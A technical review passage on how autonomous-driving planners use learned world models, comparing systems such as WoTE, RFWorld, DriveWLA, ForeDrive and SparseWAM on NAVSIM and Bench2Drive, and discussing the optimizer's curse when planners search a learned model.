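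On nuScenes, VAD's trajectories were on average 0.72 metres from the human driver's when it received the correct command, and 0.22% of them collided. With a random command, the figures were 1.02 metres and 0.93%. When Drive-WM chose among the three commands, they were 0.80 metres and 0.26%. Drive-WM could therefore usually find a good direction from its generated videos. But a navigation system normally supplies that direction already, and the test was open-loop. A fairer test would be whether the planner chooses well between going and waiting.

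One advantage of video over a list of objects is that it can show hazards such as standing water on the road, which a detector trained on cars and lanes would miss. Wang and colleagues gave some generated videos to GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and it rated ways of dealing with the water.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, consider video generation too slow for a moving car. Their system, WoTE, fuses camera images and lidar into a small overhead grid of features, as small as 8 × 8 cells. It starts from 256 typical human trajectories and adjusts each one to the scene. For every candidate, the world model predicts the grid two seconds ahead and then, from that prediction, four seconds ahead. Another network takes the present and predicted grids and estimates the five parts of the PDM score,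 plus an imitation score for how closely the candidate resembles expert driving. In the notation used for the PDM score, the planner picks the candidate with the highest value of

0.1 × log(imitation) + 0.5 × log NC + 0.5 × log DAC + log(5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C)

Apart from the imitation term, this is a reweighted logarithm of the PDM score.

The log contains only one future, so Li and colleagues use the nuPlan simulator to train the model on 256. The simulator drives a simulated ego car along each trajectory, and the resulting overhead maps and subscores become the training targets. This avoids one kind of confounding, because the simulator imposes every trajectory. But WoTE can't learn anything subtler about other drivers' reactions than nuPlan's cars show, and those cars either replay the log or follow a formula.

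WoTE takes 18.7 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre graphics card. The card processes candidate trajectories in parallel, so scoring 256 takes only 1.5 milliseconds longer than scoring 64. In a shortened training run, giving the scoring network the predicted grids raised the PDM score from 83.2 to 85.6, and the full run reached 88.3. Using only the imitation score, which estimates what a human would do, gave 83.5. Using only the simulator's criteria, which estimate what would happen, gave 83.6, so combining the two added about two points.

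The closed-loop gain was much smaller. Li and colleagues added their scoring method to an existing system called TCP and tested it on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The share of routes driven without any penalty rose from 30.0% to 31.4%, or three more routes.

### Searching in latents

Zhu and colleagues wanted to measure how well a world model can steer a car without a trained driving policy. Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design associated with Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors. It predicts the latent of the next image rather than its pixels, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the appearance of every leaf. JEPAs can collapse, which means that the network gives every image the same latent, so its predictions are always correct but useless for planning. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a training penalty that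 pushes the latents towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

To choose a trajectory, the planner first encodes a goal image as a latent, z. It then takes 256 candidates from a library of human trajectories and rolls each one out over eight half-second steps. Each rollout ends in a predicted latent ẑ, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest cost

C = ‖z − ẑ‖²

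Earlier models of this type, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, took 92 and 101 seconds per scene for the same search. They represent an image as many patches, and the predictor compares every patch with every other, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of patches. Zhu and colleagues added a small trainable layer that merges the patches into a sixteenth as many and shortens the description of each to a quarter of its length. The search then took 0.8 seconds, with similar driving scores on a sample of 100 scenes. That is still long enough for the oncoming car in the left-turn example to travel 12 metres.

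Further compression made the chosen trajectories much less accurate. LeWM, which summarises each image in a single vector, took 0.7 seconds, but its trajectories ended an average of 14.6 metres from the human driver's endpoint, compared with 4.0 metres for the best version of AD-E2E-JEPA that searched 256 candidates. Training on longer rollouts also improved accuracy. A version trained to predict only one step ahead missed by 6.2 metres, probably because its errors accumulated when it used its own predictions as input.

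AD-E2E-JEPA scored 67.3 on the second version of NAVSIM, whose score adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Searching 8,192 candidates raised this to 72.9 but took 18.2 seconds per scene. The highest score that Zhu and colleagues list for a trained policy is 91.7, from WA-JEPA.

Much of this gap comes from the cost function, which measures only how closely the predicted scene matches the goal. A trajectory that clips a kerb on the way to the goal gets no penalty for it. When Zhu and colleagues left out the safety terms that multiply the score, AD-E2E-JEPA got 84.1 with 256 candidates and 86.5 with 8,192. A 4.0-metre miss is also a large error for goals that averaged only 20 metres away, and it is easily enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

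In another respect the test was easier than driving. The goal image was the one the car's camera recorded four seconds later, which a planner on the road doesn't have. That image also shows what the traffic did after the human's choice, so in a left-turn recording where the human waited, the best match is to wait. The search finds the action that leads to a given image, but a planner at a junction has to find one that leads to a good outcome, so AD-E2E-JEPA is more a test of the world model than a way to drive.

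Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWorld-JEPA*, make the related point that consistent latent predictions don't by themselves establish which candidate trajectory leads to better driving. Their system keeps the scores of an ordinary planner and predicts a latent future for each candidate. A trained network then compares each candidate with its predicted future and adjusts the planner's scores within fixed limits. The method uses only the car's observations and proposed trajectories, so it needs no goal image.

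### Scoring without a rollout

Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that predicting a complete future for each candidate trajectory may be wasteful if a planner only needs to rank them, and that step-by-step rollouts accumulate errors. Their system, RFWorld, computes a single overhead grid of features for the scene, which they call a shared memory, and uses it to score all 1,024 candidates.

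During training, an extra branch has to reconstruct overhead maps of several future moments from this memory, so the memory must include information about how the scene will develop. The system doesn't use this branch when the car is driving. For each point of a candidate trajectory, the system samples features from a few places in the memory near that point, and a network turns them into the same kinds of subscore that WoTE predicts.

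Wang and colleagues tested the two components separately on NAVSIM. Their "world model" is the network that turns the overhead features into the shared memory.

| World model | Trained to predict future maps | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 88.9 |
| No | Yes | 89.4 |
| Yes | No | 88.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 90.5 |

The world model slightly lowered the score when it was trained without future maps as targets. The score rose steadily as Wang and colleagues used more future moments in training, from 88.4 with none to 89.5 with two and 90.5 with eight. The improvement therefore came from information about the future, since the larger network didn't help without it. The total gain over the plain system is 1.6 points.

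On the same graphics card, RFWorld evaluated 1,024 candidate trajectories in 37.5 milliseconds, compared with 49.2 for WoTE. It also scored higher, at 90.5 against 88.7. On Bench2Drive, both completed 31.4% of routes without penalty.

Unlike WoTE, RFWorld uses the same traffic forecast for all 1,024 candidate trajectories because its memory doesn't depend on the candidate. PDM-Closed does the same with its constant-speed forecast. RFWorld's information about the consequences of a particular trajectory comes from its scoring network, which learned from subscores that a simulator computed for each one. This makes RFWorld closer to Hydra-MDP, which also learns to predict a simulator's scores, than to a system that simulates alternatives while driving.

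### What-ifs inside a reasoning trace

WoTE and RFWorld rank finished candidate trajectories, but a system can also use a forecast to revise a plan while producing it. *UniDrive-WM* (2026) describes a model that generates images of the scene it expects from its plan and uses them to improve the trajectory. Vision-language-action models are language models adapted to take camera images and output driving actions. Some of them, such as Alpamayo-1.5, produce reasoning before they output a trajectory, and other systems build the forecast into this kind of reasoning.

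*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) replaces written reasoning with what-if reasoning in latent representations. Its model, LCDrive, first encodes where the nearest road users are. It then proposes one second of driving and predicts a latent summarising where those road users will be, relative to the ego car, during that second. It uses this prediction to propose the next second, and continues until it has covered five seconds. It works through a second alternative in the same way before outputting the trajectory the car will drive, which can differ from both alternatives.

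To teach the model this format, Tan and colleagues sampled proposals from an earlier version of it. For the predicted latents, they recalculated the recorded positions of the other road users as seen from where each proposal would have put the ego car. The other road users therefore move as they did in the recording, whatever the proposal, as in NAVSIM. The model learns geometry from these examples, but not how other road users react. In a final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for final trajectories close to the human's.

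Tan and colleagues tested it on 23,758 recorded clips. The error is the average distance from the human's path over 6.4 seconds.

| Reasoning before the trajectory | Error (m) | Off the road within 5 s (%) | Collision within 5 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 | 5.279 | 2.207 |
| Written text | 1.650 | 3.005 | 0.905 |
| Latent | 1.668 | 3.536 | 1.591 |
| Latent, after reinforcement learning | 1.626 | 3.292 | 0.836 |
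| The same, with true positions of other road users | 1.197 | 3.443 | 0.867 |

Latent reasoning with reinforcement learning clearly beat no reasoning, and it roughly matched written reasoning from a model trained on more than a hundred times as much driving. In the last row, giving the model the true future positions of everyone else cut its distance from the human's path by a quarter but didn't reduce collisions, which is odd for a system meant to simulate consequences. Part of the improvement may come from the other cars' recorded movements, which reveal something about what the human did.

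In Tan and colleagues' own figures, written reasoning had a lower error than LCDrive in nine of the fifteen types of scenario, although they write that LCDrive had the lower error in every type. The nine include following a lead vehicle (1.455 metres against 1.708) and reacting to a car that cuts in (1.884 against 2.385), where a forecast of other cars ought to help most. LCDrive's overall lead comes largely from general driving, which makes up 30% of the clips.

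*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explicitly avoids a separate world model and instead describes the hypothetical consequences of a plan in words. The model first drafts a plan for the next 6.4 seconds as a timed list of actions such as "accelerate", "straight" and "keep lane". Before it outputs a trajectory, it can write a paragraph about what would go wrong if the car followed the draft, then write a corrected plan. In one published example, the draft fails to slow down, the critique mentions a crossing pedestrian, and the corrected plan slows down and waits.

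To build the training examples, Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model twice on each recorded scene, once with its own draft plan and once with the plan that the human driver had in effect followed. They kept the scenes in which the human's plan led to a clearly better trajectory. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then wrote an explanation of why each draft was worse and how to change it.

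Without information about the route, the model with critiques brought the error of its best trajectory out of six down from 0.841 to 0.765 metres, and the share of trajectories that collided fell from 2.24% to 1.91%. It wrote a critique in about 15% of cases, mostly difficult ones. Peng and colleagues then forced the same model to behave differently:

| Version | Error, best of six (m) | Error, average of six (m) |
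|---|---|---|
| No critiques in training | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Critiques when the model chooses | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Critiques blocked | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Critique every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |
| Extra training on the same hard scenes, no critiques | 0.791 | 1.504 |

Blocking the critiques kept about two thirds of the improvement in the best trajectory and made the average trajectory better. Training on the same hard scenes without any critiques did almost exactly as well as blocking them. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from extra training on scenes the model used to get wrong, with a smaller contribution from the what-if reasoning. Critiquing every plan made the results worse, perhaps because every critique in the training data ended in a change of plan, so the model learned to change good plans too.

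These critiques probably don't involve simulation. LCDrive computes a state for each future second, although its traffic can't react, but Counterfactual VLA computes no such state. Its network outputs sentences like "the car would reach the pedestrian" after training on explanations written by a model that had been given the human's plan. The network might represent the motion of the car and the pedestrian internally, and a model with good enough general knowledge could state consequences correctly without a separate simulator. But Peng and colleagues measure whether the corrected plan is closer to the human's, which a model can achieve by learning what humans do in such scenes. A better test would keep the scene fixed, change only the draft, and check the predicted consequences against a simulator.

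### In the car or only in training

*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three uses of driving world models: simulating future scenes, providing compact states in which to plan, and adding a training signal for end-to-end networks. A car whose network was trained with this signal doesn't necessarily simulate anything when it drives.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveVLA-W0* that a driving model with billions of parameters learns too little from copying trajectories, because a trajectory is only a few numbers. They therefore also train the model to predict camera images from earlier images and actions. When the car drives, the system skips image prediction to save time and goes straight from camera images to a trajectory. It can still generate the images the camera would record if the car slowed down, but it doesn't use them to choose an action.

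The extra training helped most when there was a lot of data. With 70 million frames, it reduced one version's distance from the human path by 28.8% and its collision rate by 19.7%. For another version, the reductions were 3.7% and 15.9%. With 700,000 frames, each version got worse on one of the two measures. The test set for these comparisons had only 100 scenes, so the collision rates depend on few events. On NAVSIM, learning from images alone raised the PDM score from 80.7 to 84.1, and learning from images paired with actions raised it to 85.6, so most of the gain came from learning how scenes look and change, and the rest from learning how the car's own actions change the view.

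Other systems belong partly in this category. RFWorld predicts future maps only during training. Zhu and colleagues found that the compression layer from AD-E2E-JEPA also helps ordinary imitation learning, raising the score from 80.2 to 85.4 without any rollouts while driving. Drive-WM can also generate training data. When Wang and colleagues shifted the ego car half a metre sideways, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.22% to 1.59%. Extra training on generated video of such positions lowered it to 0.91%, still about four times the rate without the shift.

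| System | What it predicts while driving | Time per decision | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | An overhead grid for each of 256 candidates | 18.7 ms | NVIDIA L20 |
| WoTE | The same | 37.0 ms | NVIDIA RTX 3090 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | Latents for each of 256 candidates | 800 ms | NVIDIA A100 |
| RFWorld | One memory for all 1,024 candidates | 37.5 ms | NVIDIA RTX 3090 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | No future | 74.3 ms | NVIDIA H200 |

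These cards are made for data centres or desktop computers, and the same system took twice as long on one as on another, so the times don't show how fast any of the systems would run in a car.

Company researchers worked on several of these systems. Yinwang, a driving-technology company set up by Huawei, helped develop DriveVLA-W0, and one of RFWorld's authors is affiliated with Xiaomi's car business. Both systems use predicted futures in training but don't generate them on the road, which suits a car with limited computing power. NVIDIA researchers worked on both LCDrive, which predicts latents before every trajectory, and Counterfactual VLA, which has no world model. All four are research systems and may differ from what runs in cars on sale.

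Waymo's December 2025 account of its own cars includes a large model that is at least partly a world model, because it forecasts what other road users will do. Waymo does not specify in that account whether the model predicts a separate future for each candidate trajectory.

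## Whether planners use the futures their world models predict

AD-E2E-JEPA has to use its predictions to plan, because it chooses between candidate trajectories only by comparing their predicted latents with the goal. In many newer systems, often called world action models, one part of the network predicts latents for the next few seconds, and another part generates a trajectory with those latents as one input among several. The second part may have learned to rely on the current camera image and the ego car's speed instead, in which case the prediction doesn't affect the driving.

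Researchers can test whether a planner uses its predicted futures by deleting them from a trained system, or replacing them with wrong ones, and seeing whether the plan changes. They can also train a second system without predicted futures and compare the scores. The first test shows whether a particular network relies on its predictions, and the second shows whether having predictions improves the score, since a network trained without them can learn another way to plan. A network that relies heavily on its predictions might therefore have scored about as well if it had been trained without them.

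### Deleting the future and retraining without it

In *DriveWLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on one system. Its world model, adapted from a video generator, takes the last four front-camera frames and produces two future latents, one for the next two seconds and one for the two after that. The system never turns these latents into images. A vision-language model interprets the scene, and a third part generates a trajectory using information from the other two. All scores here are PDM scores and subscores on NAVSIM.

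| Version | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.0 | 97.2 | 90.8 |
| Same network, future latents set to zero | 81.2 | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| Same network, future latents removed | 77.7 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Retrained on past frames only | 83.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |

The drop of almost seven points in the third row overstates the value of the predictions, because much of it comes from damage to the network. The trajectory part reads its inputs through attention, which divides a fixed total weight among them. If the future latents normally took 30% of the weight (an invented figure), removing them would make every other input count 1.43 times as much, which never happened in training. Wang and colleagues note that removal changes the attention structure. With its future latents removed, the network scored lower than their version without a world model, which scored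 86.2. Setting the latents to zero is less disruptive because their places in the network remain, though a block of zeros also never occurred in training.

The retrained version, which sees only the past, is the fairest comparison because it keeps the full system's pretrained video network, number of parameters and other two parts, and it had a full training run to adapt to having no future latents. It scored 89.8, which is 3.6 points more than the system with no world model (86.2) and 1.0 less than the full system. Most of the world model's contribution therefore comes from a good representation of what the cameras have already recorded.

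Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two latents also give the full system extra computation, which might help whatever they contain. They need not contain a forecast, since the only training signal at this stage was the human driver's trajectory. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the movement of other road users from the latents. For moving objects, the average error over four seconds was 8.7 metres using only the object's current position and 6.0 metres with the latents added, so the latents contain information about the future. But a simple predictor that used each object's last few positions had an error of only 1.8 metres. Adding the latents to that predictor lowered its error by about 10%, compared with adding zeros.

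### Giving the planner a wrong future

ForeDrive predicts latents for one, two, three and four seconds ahead from a single front-camera image and the ego car's state. It mixes them into its representation of the present, and its planner then refines 20 preset trajectories. In *ForeDrive*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a trained version on 12,147 NAVSIM scenes and changed only the future latents that the planner received.

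| Future latents given to the planner | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own predictions | 98.7 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Encoded from the real later images | 98.9 | 96.0 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| Own predictions in shuffled order | 98.7 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Zeros | 98.9 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 88.0 |
| The present, repeated | 98.3 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
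| Predictions for a different scene | 98.0 | 93.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

If the planner ignored its predictions, every row would have the same score. Replacing the predicted future with zeros made the car more cautious, with less progress and slightly fewer collisions. Replacing it with another scene's future lowered the collision subscore by 0.7 points, equivalent to about 85 more scenes with a collision. About 270 more scenes also failed the time-to-collision check. Wrong futures were more dangerous than missing ones, which would be a serious problem on the road if the world model made a confident mistake.

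The latents describe the road as well as the traffic, so latents from a different scene might show a bend where the road is straight. Repeating the present latents is a cleaner test because it keeps the road correct and removes only the movement. This lowered the time-to-collision subscore almost as much as using a different scene's latents did, which suggests that the planner uses some information about how the scene will change.

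Shuffling the order of the four latents had no effect on any subscore, so ForeDrive's planner doesn't use the order. A planner that simulated consequences would need to know it, because a cyclist who crosses the ego car's path in one second calls for different driving from one who crosses in four. The latents did contain usable information about order. When Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the human driver's path from them, its average error was 1.55 metres in the right order and 2.52 metres in a shuffled one.

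Giving ForeDrive's planner the real future added only 0.2 points. This agrees with Distelzweig and colleagues' finding that perfect predictions didn't improve other planners. But the result may underestimate the value of foresight, because ForeDrive's planner had learned to work with its own predictions, which are smoother than encodings of real images.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also retrained the system. It scored 88.9 without any future prediction, 89.0 when it predicted future latents during training but the planner couldn't read them, and 89.6 when the planner could read them along with a forecast of the ego car's speed and acceleration. Scores from three training runs of the finished system with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the 0.7 gain is probably real, and nearly all of it came from reading the predictions.

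The gain from predicted futures shrinks when the planner gets better in other ways. One component of ForeDrive directs each candidate trajectory's attention to the part of the image that its path crosses. This component, which involves no prediction, raised the score to 89.5 by itself. Adding the predicted futures then raised it to 89.9. Predicting them takes about 26 of the system's 58 milliseconds per decision.

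More accurate predictions didn't lead to better driving either. The version whose predicted latents best matched the real ones scored 87.9, the lowest of four training schemes, while the full system scored 89.9 with a clearly worse match. The separate network that estimated the human's path was also more accurate with ForeDrive's predicted latents (1.55 metres of error) than with encodings of the real later images (2.10 metres). So ForeDrive's predicted future seems to be partly a guess about what a human driver would do next.

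### A future predicted before the plan

DriveWLA and ForeDrive predict one future for the scene, regardless of the trajectory, and then plan with it. WoTE instead predicts a separate future for each candidate trajectory. In a left turn where human drivers usually wait, a system like DriveWLA or ForeDrive may predict that the ego car stays put while the oncoming car passes. This prediction belongs on the association rung of Pearl's ladder because it describes what usually follows a scene like this one, including what the driver usually does. A planner can use it without comparing going with waiting.

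Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, tested which way the information should flow. Their system compresses each camera frame into 16 tokens (small vectors of numbers) and refines the future tokens and the trajectory together, starting from random noise. An attention mask determines which parts of the network can read which others. They trained three versions:

- With the trajectory unable to read the future, the system scored 88.7.
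- With each able to read the other, it also scored 88.7.
- With the trajectory able to read the future but not the reverse, it scored 89.1.

A simulation of consequences requires the predicted future to depend on what the ego car does, and only the version with two-way reading allows this. That version did no better than the one in which the planner couldn't see the predicted future at all. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the unfinished trajectory, which corrupts the prediction. Similarly, letting information flow back from the trajectory lowered DriveWLA's score from 90.8 to 90.4. Another likely reason is that the recordings contain only one action per scene, so training never rewards a network for predicting the result of a different action.

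Reading the future adds only 0.4 points, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. SparseWAM's best-known result, a PDM score of 92.6, comes from generating 64 trajectories and choosing one with a trained scorer, which added 3.5 points. Each trajectory comes with its own imagined future, but the scorer takes only the trajectory, the current frame and the ego car's state as inputs, so it doesn't use the imagined futures directly when choosing what the car does.

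SimWAM and Metis, like DriveVLA-W0, predict future images only in training. They keep the predicted video out of the trajectory's inputs, so the car can run without the part that generates video. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SimWAM without reinforcement learning scored 90.3 and took 400 milliseconds per decision, compared with 90.9 and 829 milliseconds for DriveVA, which generates the future while driving.

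Researchers disagree about the same question for world action models in general, including those that control robots. *Fast-WAM* (2026) uses video prediction in training but skips it at run time, and suggests that the main value of video prediction may lie in better internal representations. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) calls the need for a predicted future at run time "still contested". In November, *iWAM* (2026) reported that systems built like Fast-WAM generalise worse than ones that plan from a generated future, and looked for a way to get the same benefit without generating the future. If that holds for driving, tests on familiar scenes would understate how much a predicted future helps.

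### Deciding how far to imagine

A slow planner pays for its predictions in other ways. In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, DriveWLA scored 41.5 when the simulation paused while the system computed. When the simulation kept running, it scored 29.4, because each new plan arrived on average 1.73 seconds late. (Future prediction is only part of that delay.)

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, let the system decide in each scene how much to imagine. RISE predicts the future one second at a time, up to four seconds. After each step, a small network decides whether to predict another second or stop and plan. To train it, Lu and colleagues planned each training scene at every depth and recorded the planning score q and the computing cost c. At depth h, the right decision is to continue if some greater depth j satisfies

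(q_j − q_h) − λ × (c_j − c_h) > 0

Here c is the number of steps taken and λ is the penalty per step, 0.005 by default. Suppose the score would be 0.90 now, 0.90 after one more step and 0.93 after two. One more step would not raise the score, but two would raise it by 0.03 for a total penalty of 0.01, so the system should continue.

When Lu and colleagues planned the test scenes at every depth of imagination, 1,248 scenes scored best with no imagined future, 4,036 with three seconds and 2,180 with four. Imagining all four seconds lowered the average score from 89.9 to 88.4 in the scenes that did best with none, and raised it from 88.5 to 91.1 in the scenes that did best with four. These comparisons overstate the pattern, because the scenes were sorted by the same scores being compared. Even if depth only changed each plan at random, some scenes would score best at zero and others at four.

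The trained decision network's results are better evidence, because the network has to decide without knowing the scores. It scored 90.8 on the second version of NAVSIM, averaging 2.4 steps and 287 milliseconds. Stopping at random scored 89.5. Stopping when successive predictions became similar scored 89.7 and took 309 milliseconds.

But RISE also edits its predictions. Before planning, it adjusts the imagined latents slightly to lower their predicted risk, so the planner works from a future that is a little safer than the one the world model predicted. A higher score may therefore not come from more accurate predictions. RISE's published scores on the first version of NAVSIM are also inconsistent. Its subscores imply a PDM score of at least 95.5, even if every failure fell in a different scene, but the reported score is 91.5. The error is probably in the progress subscore of 98.3, since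 human drivers get 87.5.

Lu and colleagues built the CounterDrive dataset to teach RISE about danger. They gave a video generator a frame from a real drive and a description of an incident, and it produced a ten-second clip. People then checked the clips, discarded badly distorted ones, and marked when each incident began and whether the ego car caused it. The part made from NAVSIM scenes has 5,013 training clips and 1,000 test clips. RISE is trained to rate the generated incident as riskier than the real drive it started from.

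Without the CounterDrive dataset, the system did no better than chance at telling dangerous futures from safe ones, scoring 0.49 to 0.52 where chance is 0.5. With it, the system scored 0.93 to 0.96. The test clips came from the same generator as the training clips, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that generator depicts accidents. Adding the dataset alone raised the PDM score from 89.7 to 90.5. Lu and colleagues call the clips counterfactual, but each shows an accident invented on request, not what another action would have caused in the original drive.

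### Changing what a network expects of another car

The tests so far changed or removed the whole predicted future. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* instead changed the prediction for individual cars inside three policies that have no separate world model to remove: one trained by behavioural cloning, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART.

The method uses linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. One probe estimates which square of an 8 × 8 grid a neighbouring car will occupy one to four seconds from now, and another estimates where the ego car will be. To change the neighbouring car's predicted position, the researchers took the first probe's direction for a different square and added it to the network's representation of that car. They then checked whether the second probe's estimate changed.

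The plan changed in about six cases out of ten for each policy. Most cases put another car in the ego car's way or otherwise called for a new plan, and the rest corrected a mistaken prediction. The behavioural cloning policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up.

This is better evidence of use than finding a forecast inside the network, because the researchers imposed the change and the plan changed as a result. But the change was in the plan decoded by the probe, not in the path the car drove. The grid is also coarse enough to hide a shift of a few metres, so the plan may have changed in more cases than were detected.

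The same work also shows that a network can use information about other cars badly. The behavioural cloning policy's internal signal about nearby cars became clearly concentrated around the ego car only in the last second before a collision. When the researchers removed other cars from the simulation, which should have made driving easier, the policies left the road more often and made less progress. They had apparently learned to depend on traffic in ways that had little to do with avoiding it.

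### Strong policies without a predicted future

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes py123d_garage v0.2, an open training recipe released in November. Its 68-million-parameter driving policy takes the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points on the route ahead. A planner turns these into a trajectory. The description includes no step that predicts the future scene, either in training or on the road.

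Training took less than a day on eight graphics cards and used about 1,800 hours of public driving data. KE:SAI reports that the policy beat Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator AlpaSim. Using the same weights on six benchmarks, it performed about as well as the best published policies trained only to imitate people.

The recipe mainly addresses the copycat problem. In the first stage, the network learns to perceive the scene without knowing the ego car's speed, so it can't learn to keep going at the same speed by default. The planner gets the speed in the second stage and the route points in the third, though 75% of the training examples in that stage have no route points.

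This result shows that a policy can match strong imitators without an explicit simulation. It is weaker evidence on whether simulation would help, because the Alpamayo models it beat write out reasoning and don't roll out a future for each candidate. KE:SAI's comparison across the six benchmarks also leaves out policies that improved through practice in simulation. The probing results show that a network with no world model can still predict internally what other cars will do.

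### What one point on NAVSIM can show

The PDM score can rise by one point because the car avoids a complete failure in one more scene out of 100, or because it makes 2.4 points more progress in every scene, since progress has a weight of 5/12. When Wang, Li and colleagues set DriveWLA's future latents to zero, the PDM score fell by 1.1 points. Progress fell by 2.8 points, which is enough to explain the whole loss, and the collision subscore didn't get worse. In that test, the predicted future mainly helped the car get a little further in four seconds.

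A difference of 0.7 to 1.0 is good evidence that the predicted latents help a planner choose a trajectory in recorded scenes, since the test has more than 12,000 scenes and the spread between training runs is 0.1. The same planner does worse with wrong latents, so it is fair to say that ForeDrive uses its predictions.

But NAVSIM's traffic doesn't react to the planner, so a gain there can't show that a planner foresees the effects of its own choices. In a recording where the human waited to turn left, a planner that always expects the oncoming car to drive through is right. A planner that correctly predicts that the oncoming driver would brake for a turning car may turn, and the benchmark records a collision. The benchmark therefore favors planners that predict the recording, and it could hide the benefit of predicting reactions.

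Closed-loop tests could also show whether the next plan corrects for a misleading predicted future, but Yang and colleagues leave them to later work, as do Wang, Gu and colleagues. DriveWLA's closed-loop results cover only the full system. None of the four world-model papers repeats its deletion or retraining test in traffic that responds to the ego car, where predicting other drivers' reactions should matter most.

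## What happens when a planner searches a learned model for the best action

When a planner does use its predictions, the candidate action with the highest predicted score may be the best one, or the model may have overestimated its score. The more candidates the planner compares, the more likely it is that the model has overestimated at least one.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a car is waiting behind a stopped van. Staying there has a true value of 1 point, and the model predicts this exactly. Mounting the kerb to get past has a true value of 0, but this manoeuvre is rare and the model was trained on few examples of it. Its prediction is therefore 0 plus a random error, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model doesn't overrate the manoeuvre on average, but the planner still chooses it whenever the error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time.

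With twenty such manoeuvres, all worth 0 and with independent errors, the planner chooses wrongly if any error exceeds 1. The probability of that is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or about 97%.

| Rare manoeuvres considered | Wrong choices | Average predicted score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.35 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.87 | 0.03 |

As the planner searches more, it chooses worse actions, while their predicted scores keep rising. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would conclude that the planner was improving.

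Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis. The example is deliberately harsh. If some of the rare manoeuvres were worth more than 1, a wider search would also find real improvements. In practice, candidate plans also tend to resemble one another, so the model makes similar errors on them, and a hundred slight variations on one plan may give it only a few independent chances to go wrong.

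### Two propositions

In November 2026, Qu and colleagues stated the problem formally for SAFER, their driving planner. Let J(a) be the score the model predicts for a candidate a, and J\*(a) the score the candidate would earn on average in the real environment. The model's error is e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a). The planner picks â, the candidate with the highest J, but the best candidate is a\*, which has the highest J\*.

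Their first proposition is

E[e(â)] ≥ E[J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] ≥ 0

On average, the planner overestimates the value of the plan it chooses by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. In the first row of the table, the overestimate is 0.24 and the loss is 0.16. The overestimate is at least as large as the loss because the model scores the chosen plan â at least as high as the best plan a\*, and its score for a\* is correct on average, so its average score for â is at least the true value of a\*.

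This proposition assumes that the list of candidates is fixed in advance, that each candidate has a definite true score, and that the model is unbiased for every candidate, meaning its errors would average to zero over repeated training on fresh data. SAFER doesn't fully meet the first condition, because it places some candidates near those the model has just scored highly. The third condition fails whenever confounding pushes the predictions in one direction, as in the pulling-out example.

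The second proposition needs none of these assumptions:

0 ≤ J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*) ≤ |e(â)| + |e(a\*)|

The chosen candidate can be worse than the best one by at most the sum of the model's errors on those two candidates. The model scored the chosen candidate at least as high as the best one, so any real gap between them must come from errors in those two scores. A low average error over a test set therefore guarantees little, because the planner may pick one of the few candidates where the error is large, and nobody knows in advance which two candidates' errors will matter.

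A better search algorithm can't remove this loss. Qu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, their planner converges on the plan with the highest predicted score as the number of samples grows. Once it has converged, all of the remaining loss comes from the model.

### Why logs of good driving make it worse

A learned model's coverage is the set of states and actions represented in its training data. The model's predictions are reliable within its coverage, but a planner that stays there can hardly drive better than the people in the data. Better actions, such as braking later or pulling out earlier, might lie outside the coverage, but the model's predictions about them are based on little evidence.

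In most fields a planner could try such actions and learn from the results, but in driving many of them would cause crashes, and nobody can deliberately crash cars on public roads to collect data. Logs of competent driving contain few crashes, so they provide little evidence of what happens after a bad action.

Unlike in the van example, the resulting errors are probably biased toward safe outcomes. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that video models trained only on good human driving tend to generate safe outcomes for dangerous actions. Given a trajectory that steered off the road, one such model, Vista, generated a video that didn't follow it. A planner that scored this video would give a dangerous plan the score of a safe one.

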